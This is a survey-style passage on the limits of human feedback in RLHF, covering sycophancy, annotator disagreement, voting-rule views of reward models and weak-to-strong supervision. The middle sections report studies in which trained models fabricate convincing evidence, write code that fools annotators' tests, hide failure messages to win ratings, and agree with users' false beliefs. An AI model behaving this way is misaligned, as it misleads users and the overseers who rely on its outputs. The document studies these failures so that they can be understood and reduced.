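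Newer measurements suggest that annotators' taste for agreement is real but uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test cases, its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how often annotators chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

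| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare two models' answers, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Many pairs were ties. When one answer was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

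Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the explanation that models flatter users because annotators generally prefer agreement. Much of the preference is for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. But they add that a reward model could learn from those cases to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. A small preference can also have a large effect after optimisation, as the arithmetic above shows. The differences between datasets suggest that developers can reduce the bias by changing who labels the answers and the instructions they receive.

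Annotators aren't the only source of sycophancy. In the same study, training a small model on grading rules that emphasised values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with rules that played them down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models, without further training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families in which simply stating the user's opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Such figures measure how common the behaviour is, but not how much of it comes from human labels.

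### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Biased labels do the most damage if they train a policy to make errors that people can't detect. Wen and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could compare annotators' judgments with the correct answers.

In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Annotators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and annotators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people for the first task and 10 for the second, and paid them more for correct decisions.

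They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the annotators checked code. This reward correlated with the annotators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two annotators.

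| Reward used in training | Change in answers accepted | Annotators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, annotators accepted more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly rose, and with the Chatbot Arena votes it fell slightly.

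In the first row, training lowered the annotators' judge accuracy to 41.5%. Annotators who start out right more than half the time can therefore fall below half because of what the policy has learned to write. At 41.5% accuracy, a majority vote of eleven annotators would be right only 28% of the time if their errors were independent and every question were equally hard.

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some programs written by the trained coding model passed every test an annotator wrote but failed most of the full test set. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so annotators had to rely more on their tests.

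The annotators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's output. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs. When the researchers trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled annotators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

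The results may not hold for larger models, or for annotators with more time or better tools. The programming result also depends on a simulated reward rather than one learned from labels. Still, the Chatbot Arena experiment used ordinary human preferences and training methods, and nobody designed its reward to encourage deception.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators can also share an error because they all lack the same information. When an AI agent installs software, for example, they may see only the log it leaves behind. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in such cases. They assume that annotators form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and choose between outputs based on how valuable they expect each to be given that belief.

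An example based on one of theirs, with invented values, shows the problem. An agent can either try to install a program, with a 50% chance of success, or not try. Success is worth 10 points and not trying is worth 0. A failure is worth −6 if the error message is visible and −8 if it is hidden, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. Hidden failures and not trying both leave an empty log. When annotators see an empty log, they think there is a 25% chance that it conceals a failure, so they value it at −2.

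| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1 | 4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because annotators give it the highest ratings when it does. Adding more annotators won't fix this if they all see the same empty log and interpret it the same way. Hiding errors would stop looking better to them than showing errors only if they were much more suspicious and believed that an empty log hides a failure at least 75% of the time.

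Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to annotators. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to annotators. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which annotators overrate what happened, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underrate it. Then:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose no policy is both truly the best and the best-looking. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left-hand side goes up. Then $E^+$ must rise, $E^-$ must fall, or both. In the example, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 3 when the agent switches from showing errors to hiding them.

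The paper uses "deceptive inflation" to mean a rise in $E^+$ that makes a policy look better, with or without intent to deceive. It uses "overjustification" to mean a fall in $E^-$ that leaves users worse off. For example, an agent might print a long log to prove that it did the work when a short one would have served its users better.

The theorem describes policies that have reached the optimum for a reward learned from unlimited comparisons, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not how far a real policy would move in that direction. Annotators who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would value it correctly on average, even without seeing everything. But nobody knows a policy that well while training is still changing it.

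### Modelling what annotators believe

Developers could interpret labels more accurately if they knew what the annotators believed. In the earlier robot experiment, annotators approved when the hand only seemed to be grasping the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as a judgment of what the annotators thought they saw. The reward model would then learn to reward grasping the object rather than placing the hand in front of the camera.

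Knowing the beliefs isn't always enough. In the software example, the labels tell developers that annotators value an empty log at −2 compared with the other logs. Even if developers know about the 25% belief, they have only one equation for two unknown values:

$$0.25\,v_{\text{hidden failure}} + 0.75\,v_{\text{not trying}} = -2$$

The true values of −8 and 0 fit, but so do 10 and −6, which would make a hidden failure as good as a success. More comparisons of logs can't show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences in value remain undetermined in general, and show that in some cases nothing important remains undetermined. In those cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

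Researchers compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for annotators' beliefs in four small simulated settings. The ordinary version never found the best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels didn't determine the values there either. The simulated annotators' beliefs were also known exactly, unlike those of real people.

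Lang and Forré try to make the approach more practical. Real annotators probably don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe annotators' beliefs by features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Developers wouldn't need the exact list of features, only a model flexible enough to represent the annotators' values and feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they don't test the idea in the paper.

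### Correcting labels with a small trusted set

Developers can also pay for a few much more reliable labels, such as those from experts who have the full log and plenty of time. Suppose developers want to know how often the longer of two answers is better. Ordinary annotators choose the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a further 200 pairs, chosen at random, ordinary annotators choose it 60% of the time and experts 52%. The ordinary labels overstate how often the longer answer is better by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62% minus 8 points, or 54%.

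The trusted labels alone would have given an unbiased estimate too, but a less precise one. If the two kinds of label differ on only 20 of the 200 pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 500 trusted labels. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and it extends to training. The loss becomes:

$$L_{\text{trusted}} + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{cheap, many pairs}} - L_{\text{cheap, trusted pairs}}\big)$$

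The two losses computed from cheap labels use the same kind of biased label, so their difference averages zero and the bias cancels. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the cheap labels contribute.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out a limit. However many cheap labels developers add, the random variation in an unbiased correction generally can't fall below a floor set by the number of trusted labels, $n$. Their own method accepts some bias in return for less variation. It corrects only a share $a$ of the estimated bias, and with unlimited cheap labels the best share is:

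$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the bias of the cheap labels, and $S$ is the variance per trusted label that the cheap labels can't explain. In the example about length, $S$ is about 0.086. With a bias of 8 points, it is best to correct about 94% of the bias. If the bias were 1 point and $S$ stayed the same, it would be best to correct only about 19%, because an estimate of such a small bias from 200 pairs is mostly noise.

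Frankel and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones when trusted labels were scarce, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their cheap labels came from an AI model and their trusted ones from people. The mathematics also applies when ordinary annotators supply the cheap labels and experts supply the trusted ones, but the experiments didn't test that case.

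Trusted labels must also cover the questions on which annotators share a mistake. If one pair in a hundred is about drug interactions, a random sample of 200 trusted labels will include about two such pairs, too few to reveal that most annotators get these questions wrong. Developers can collect more trusted labels on drug interactions if they already suspect a problem and can find experts who know the right answers.

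## When annotators disagree because they want different things

Some readers of a summary of the beach post want to know how the writer feels, and others only want to know what he is asking. Developers can hire a pharmacologist to check annotators' judgments about drug interactions, but nobody has comparable expertise on whether the summary should mention that the writer is nervous. If annotators split 60–40 between a summary that mentions it and one that doesn't, nobody has made a mistake, and a reward model that favors the majority's choice isn't more accurate than the people in the minority. It may still be better in some other sense, depending on what the developers hired the annotators to do.

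### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority as representatives of the public, in which case their choices count because of who they are.

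The summarisation study used annotators to extend the researchers' judgement. So did the InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when hiring. When annotators are used this way, the right answer for each pair is the one the researchers would choose, and an annotator who sincerely prefers the other summary counts as mistaken. Averaging annotators' scores helps if it brings them closer to the researchers' choices, and researchers who dislike the result have no reason to defer to it.

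When annotators judge a fact, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct, the jury theorem applies, and averaging helps as long as most of them are right. If they are instead giving evidence about what a community prefers, the right answer is a percentage. An annotator who picks B isn't wrong just because 60% of readers would prefer A, and averaging many labels from a representative sample estimates that 60% far better than one label can. Taking a majority vote on each pair ruins the estimate because it turns 60% into 100%. Coyne also warns against using annotator agreement as a quality check here, because a good sample of a divided community should disagree.

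Cunningham's four bars all measure distance from a correct answer, so they can't apply to annotators who have the authority to settle by vote a question that reasonable people dispute. Being "more accurate" than such an annotator has no meaning, and we can only ask whether the procedure was fair. Coyne thinks annotators could have this authority if developers drew them at random from the public and agreed to be bound by their decisions, which isn't how developers treat contract annotators. He treats majority rule as a natural starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win others, but notes that some philosophers reject it.

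A single chat answer can involve all of these roles. Coyne would have designers decide its tone, knowledgeable annotators judge its facts, a sample of the community judge whether it is offensive, and representatives of the public decide its stance on a political controversy. He recommends collecting separate labels for each, but doesn't settle how to weigh them. Most annotators' instructions don't specify a role. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but weren't told by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree.

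### When the majority cares less

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer summary A, by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% strongly prefer summary B, by 5 units. If everyone labels according to their preference, A gets 60% of the labels, and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap is:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The average benefit of giving everyone A instead of B is:

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

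Pooled labels therefore rank A above B, even though B has the higher average benefit. The labels record which answer people chose but not how much they cared. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, as Meta did, recovers some of this information, though people may use the grades differently. Averaging benefits assumes that one person's unit of benefit is worth the same as another's, which some economists reject.

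Training can magnify the majority's small lead, as in the flattery example. If the supervised model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy under a penalty weight of 1 would write A 60% of the time. Under the summarisation study's weight of 0.05, the odds in favour of A would be $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, so the 40% of annotators who prefer B would almost never get it.

Voting theorists measure such losses by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit of the option a rule picks. The worst-case value of this ratio is called the rule's distortion. If people get no benefit from the summary they like less, B gives an average benefit of 2.0 and A gives 0.6, so picking A gives a ratio of 3.3. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training on preferences. If annotators always follow their preferences, however slight,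 the ratio has no upper limit. For example, when 51% of people prefer A by 0.01 units and 49% prefer B by 5, picking A gives a ratio of about 480.

Real annotators slip, however, and they slip more often when they care less. Random error has so far only cost information, but here it adds some, because people with weak preferences partly cancel each other's votes:

| How often people with the slight preference pick A | How often people with the strong preference pick B | Share of labels for A |
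|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 57% |
| 73% | 99% | 44% |
| 71% | 85% | 49% |

The third row applies the Bradley-Terry model to each person separately, with gaps of 1 and 5, and the labels favour B. The fitted scores differ by only 0.24, which still understates how much better B is on average. The last row uses the rates calculated earlier from the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and B wins narrowly. A developer who removed the slips, perhaps by asking each annotator several times and keeping their usual choice, would restore A's 60% majority and make the average person worse off.

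### The voting rule hidden in a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by Borda count when there are more than two outputs and annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture. Borda count is an election method in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it on each ballot. This summary of the result comes from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026).

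The reason lies in how the scores fit the labels. Let $\bar p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favour output $a$ over output $b$. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the adjustments to the score of $a$ cancel when:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b \bar p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side adds up how well $a$ does against each rival, which is its Borda count. The left-hand side grows with $r_a$, so outputs with higher Borda counts get higher scores.

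To see how this can differ from a majority vote, suppose there is a third summary, C, which is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60% rank the summaries A, B, C, the 40% rank them B, C, A, and no annotator makes a mistake.

| | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (B), 60% (C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (A), 100% (C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (A), 0% (B) | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its two rivals, yet the Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.3 points above A. B happens to be better for the average person, but it scores higher because it was compared with a worse version of itself. Nobody's feelings about A and B have changed. A's score could rise in the same way if the policy produced clumsy paraphrases of A.

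Sometimes no set of scores can represent the preferences. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model can do no better than score all three equally and predict an even split on every pair. More labels don't help, and a more capable model may not either. Dong and colleagues prove that a finer representation of the outputs loses less information but can also reveal more cycles like this one. In their tests on three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

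Dai and Fleisig (2024) caution in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. For example, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a policy can write endless different answers. The Borda result also assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, which developers rarely arrange.

### How much disagreement is about taste?

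Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five). Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and worked out why people might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one reason:

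| Possible reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request that could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

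Their evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. They inferred the reasons from the answers without asking the annotators, and their list has no category for inattention. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a sensible reason for almost any disagreement, including one caused by a slip. Leaving out slight preferences probably removed many slips, but not all.

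The figures show that annotators would mostly object to the style of each other's choices. Reports of a trained policy's win rate usually treat length as a bias to correct, but people also differ in how long they want answers to be. A reward model that learns a single preference for long answers is wrong for everyone who prefers short ones, even if it predicts the average annotator's choices well.

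### Asking the same person twice

Since a retest excludes differences in taste, it also helps to show how much of the disagreement between people is real. Let $t$ be the rate at which people repeat their own choices, $a$ the rate at which two people agree, and $s$ the chance that two people have the same settled preference on a pair. If everyone slips equally often and independently:

$$a = s\,t + (1-s)(1-t)$$

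Suppose people repeat 80% of their choices when shown the same pairs again, but agree with each other on only 68% of pairs. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, they would agree with each other on 80%. Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which two people want the same thing. They would agree on 80% of those pairs and, because of slips, on 20% of the rest, so $0.8s + 0.2(1 - s) = 0.68$. This gives $s = 0.8$, so two people would want different things on one pair in five.

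Researchers can rarely do this calculation, because the most widely used preference datasets hardly ever include two judgments of the same output by the same person. In the small retest of chatbot comparisons, participants repeated their own choices less often than InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another. The tasks differ, and the retest apparently counted a participant who moved from a preference to "about the same" as inconsistent. Even so, disagreement between two people is weak evidence that either has a settled taste.

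*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retesting annotators takes time and money and can make them more careless, more distracted or less strict as they tire. An annotator may therefore look less consistent in a retest than in ordinary work.

### Answers without opinions

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists have known this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey months apart often gave only weakly related answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some RLHF labels also come from people who have no opinion on the question.

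They first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 683 cases, one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the exchanges were identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged that 25 showed no real opinion, usually because there was so little to judge. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. They may have first approved of the answer's balance and later been annoyed by its evasiveness. Only one case seemed to involve a genuine view that hadn't settled. These counts cover only inconsistent scores, so they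 don't imply that most labels lack an opinion behind them.

They used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test the effect of wording. Its annotators rated how harmful various requests were. On pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

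Ghafouri and colleagues found that such answers were not only random noise, which averaging would remove. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so a filter for consistency tends to keep harsh raters whether or not they have thought harder about harm. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

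When annotators split evenly between two responses, a reward model learns to score them equally, whether the annotators have firm opposing preferences or no preference at all. Equal scores do little harm if nobody cares which response is better, but they hide any conflict between firm preferences. Asking the same annotators again can distinguish the two cases, since people with firm preferences repeat their choices. However, annotators also repeat their choices when they consistently interpret the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Developers can reduce that kind of disagreement by rewriting the instructions, but this would not resolve a conflict of values.

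### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A reward model that gives each answer a single score can reflect a split among annotators by scoring the two answers close together, and Anthropic's reward model predicted splits accurately on average. But Zhang and colleagues found that narrow gaps didn't indicate which pairs divided people. Given one pair on which people had strongly opposed preferences and one on which they agreed, Bradley-Terry models identified the divisive pair only 44% to 49% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. This was true even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Divisive pairs may often differ in obvious ways, such as length, where the model has learned the average preference and predicts it confidently.

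They then trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer. These models identified the divisive pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and they matched annotators' choices as often as the Bradley-Terry models did. A version that predicted the distribution of annotators' scores from 1 to 5 identified the divisive pair 65% of the time in HelpSteer2 but matched annotators' choices slightly less often. Developers could use these predictions to set divisive pairs aside, though they would miss many.

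In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) kept a single score but changed the training loss. They asked a language model for ten votes on each pair of answers and required a wider gap between the two scores when the votes were one-sided. For requests with several good answers, this raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the estimated split in public opinion from 0.57 to 0.63. The correlation stayed at 0.80 for requests with only one correct answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and the estimated split came from three annotators who guessed how many people in ten would prefer each answer.

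Comparisons alone can't determine how widely people's scores are spread. If a reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer A, a mean gap of 0.25 between the answers' scores with a standard deviation of 1 fits as well as a mean gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding two labels to single answers solves this, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, a bell curve of their scores must have its mean at the high bar and a standard deviation equal to the distance between the bars.

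In their experiments, a small reward model trained on MultiPref was right on 72% of RewardBench pairs with the ordinary loss, 73% when it also predicted a variance, and 78% to 82% with the extra labels. On a second benchmark, one of the models with extra labels was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. The extra labels came from other AI models, so the gains may come more from information those models supplied than from a better account of human disagreement.

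A bell curve also can't represent the example of A and B. It is symmetric, so if 60% of people prefer A, the average preference must favour A too. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a model that can predict a distribution of any shape, including one with two peaks. They report that it matched or beat comparable reward models and that its predictions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. But when only comparisons are available, they train it to give every chosen answer the same fixed lead over the rejected one, which again leaves out how much people cared.

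Developers still have to reduce the spread to one number for the policy to maximise. Using the mean ignores the spread. Fang and colleagues got better results from best-of-n when they chose answers by a cautious score that subtracted some of the spread, although they scored the results with another reward model. Such a cautious score favours answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love and others dislike.

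### A reward model for each person

If the developer knows who is asking, nobody has to lose. In the example with A and B, again counting each person's benefit from their less preferred summary as zero, the averages are:

| What people get | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.6 |
| A 60% of the time and B 40%, at random | 1.2 |
| B for everyone | 2.0 |
| Each person's favourite | 2.6 |

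Training a separate reward model from scratch for every user would take far too many labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer, in which all users share a small set of basic reward functions and each user has their own weights for combining them. One function might come to reward brevity and another warmth, although the functions needn't have such clear meanings. A new user's labels only have to determine the weights, and the paper cites work in which ten comparisons were enough.

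Personal models lose much of the benefit of pooling labels. If each of a user's labels reflects their settled taste 70% of the time, a majority of eleven labels still gets a simple preference backwards about 8% of the time. More seriously, a personal reward model learns a user's mistakes as if they were tastes. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will prefer answers that agree, and other people's labels no longer correct this. Developers could personalise only style and keep shared labels for facts, in line with Coyne's advice. Some outputs also have to be the same for everyone, such as a chatbot's policy on dangerous requests.

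Models for groups need fewer labels from each person, but somebody has to choose the groups. Coyne describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to the group the policy serves worst. If the two groups were A's supporters and B's supporters, this rule would pick B, because A's supporters lose 1 unit under B and B's supporters lose 5 under A. It would still pick B even if B's supporters were 4% of the population, although A would then have the higher average benefit.

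### Choosing the voting rule openly

Freedman proposes to replace the hidden Borda count with a vote that people can inspect. The policy writes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Her main choice is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first preferences. Under this rule, adding a near-duplicate of an answer doesn't change the result. This matters because language models often produce clusters of similar answers that would otherwise split the jury's votes.

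With summaries A, B and C, instant-runoff voting eliminates C and then B, so A wins, as it would if C had never existed. This removes the unfair advantage that B got from C, its clumsy paraphrase. But A has a lower average benefit than B, and it wins because rankings don't record how much people care either.

Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators with values meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and found that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. The test didn't show whether real users would be happier with the results. No voting rule has every property that people might want. Developers also have to generate and rank several answers for each request, and any errors in the personal reward models carry over into the jury's votes.

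## Tasks that no annotator can judge

Choosing a voting rule can help when people want different things from an answer they understand, but not when an annotator has to say whether a long proof is correct and can't follow it. Lang and Forré note that an annotator may see every line of such a proof and still not be competent to assess it.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. As with facts that no annotator knows, a reward model that already understood code might still judge it better than people could. Nobody can test this directly on such tasks, because nobody has the right answers. The researchers, then at OpenAI, instead tested a smaller version of the problem for which they had the right answers.

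### Small models in place of people

They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels for some task. This model, the weak supervisor, played the part of the annotators. It labelled a fresh set of examples, with mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

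$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, while one that only imitates its supervisor stays at 60% and has recovered none of it.

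Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, on finding the best move in chess puzzles, and on predicting the human preferences that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
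|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which supports the idea that a model can learn more from labels than the labeller knows. But the result is weakest for reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF. With the invented figures above, recovering 10% of the gap would take a student from 60% to 62%.

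The "correct" labels for reward modelling were people's choices, so they contained mistakes. Random mistakes in the test labels can't explain the poor result, because they would shrink the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor and leave the share unchanged. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language results and the reward-modelling results as an open question.

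In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, called the result "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale". He added that this was reasoning by analogy, and that annotators at the time could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students had copied some mistakes. They expect that with unlimited labels and ordinary training, a student would copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. More labels help when errors are random, but they can make the student worse when it can learn to copy the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling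 task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

One remedy gives some weight to the student's own opinion. EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the experiment, describes the simplest form, in which training replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

$$\text{target} = (1-w)\times\text{supervisor's label} + w\times\text{student's current choice}$$

Suppose the supervisor gives option A a probability of 30%, while the student rates A as more likely than B. The student's choice counts as 100% for A, so with $w$ at 0.5, the target is 65% for A, and training no longer pushes the student to switch to B. If the student was wrong to prefer A, training won't correct that mistake.

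On the language datasets, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It helped less, or made results worse, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

Other remedies also depended on the task. In chess, a chain of models, each labelling examples for the next larger one, worked better than having the smallest model label examples for the largest directly. The chain did not improve reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the requests and answers, without any preferences, did help with reward modelling, raising the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping training at the best moment as well brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels.

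Training on weak labels also improved the student in a way its answers didn't fully show. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple classifier that read the student's internal activations. Its accuracy was 72% before the student was fine-tuned and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Developers with a small set of trusted labels might therefore get more from it by training on the ordinary labels first, although this experiment didn't test how few trusted labels would be enough.

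### How people differ from small models

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they probably learn a good deal about how people think and what mistakes they make. Their training probably teaches them much less about the mistakes of small language models, which were the supervisors in the experiments. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes were hard for them to reproduce. Human mistakes might be easy for a future model to reproduce, so it could learn to predict what annotators would say instead of what is true.

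The students may also have had an unfair advantage. Their pretraining text included competent discussions of similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. Superhuman knowledge would not be in the text in that form. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this worry with an image experiment. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise stronger models that had learned from images without labels, and the students still did much better than AlexNet.

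The study also measures only the reward model's accuracy and never trains a policy against it, so it doesn't show whether a policy would exploit the student's flaws.

### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

Two theories explain when a student can beat its teacher. Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A glowing review that mentions a horrible villain can get the wrong label. But other reviews with nearly the same meaning may have the right one, and a student that treats similar texts alike can't fit the wrong label without getting those reviews wrong too.

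Whether the student corrects the rule's errors depends heavily on the student's design. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly, errors included. A student built on a language model's representation of meaning is less able to do that.

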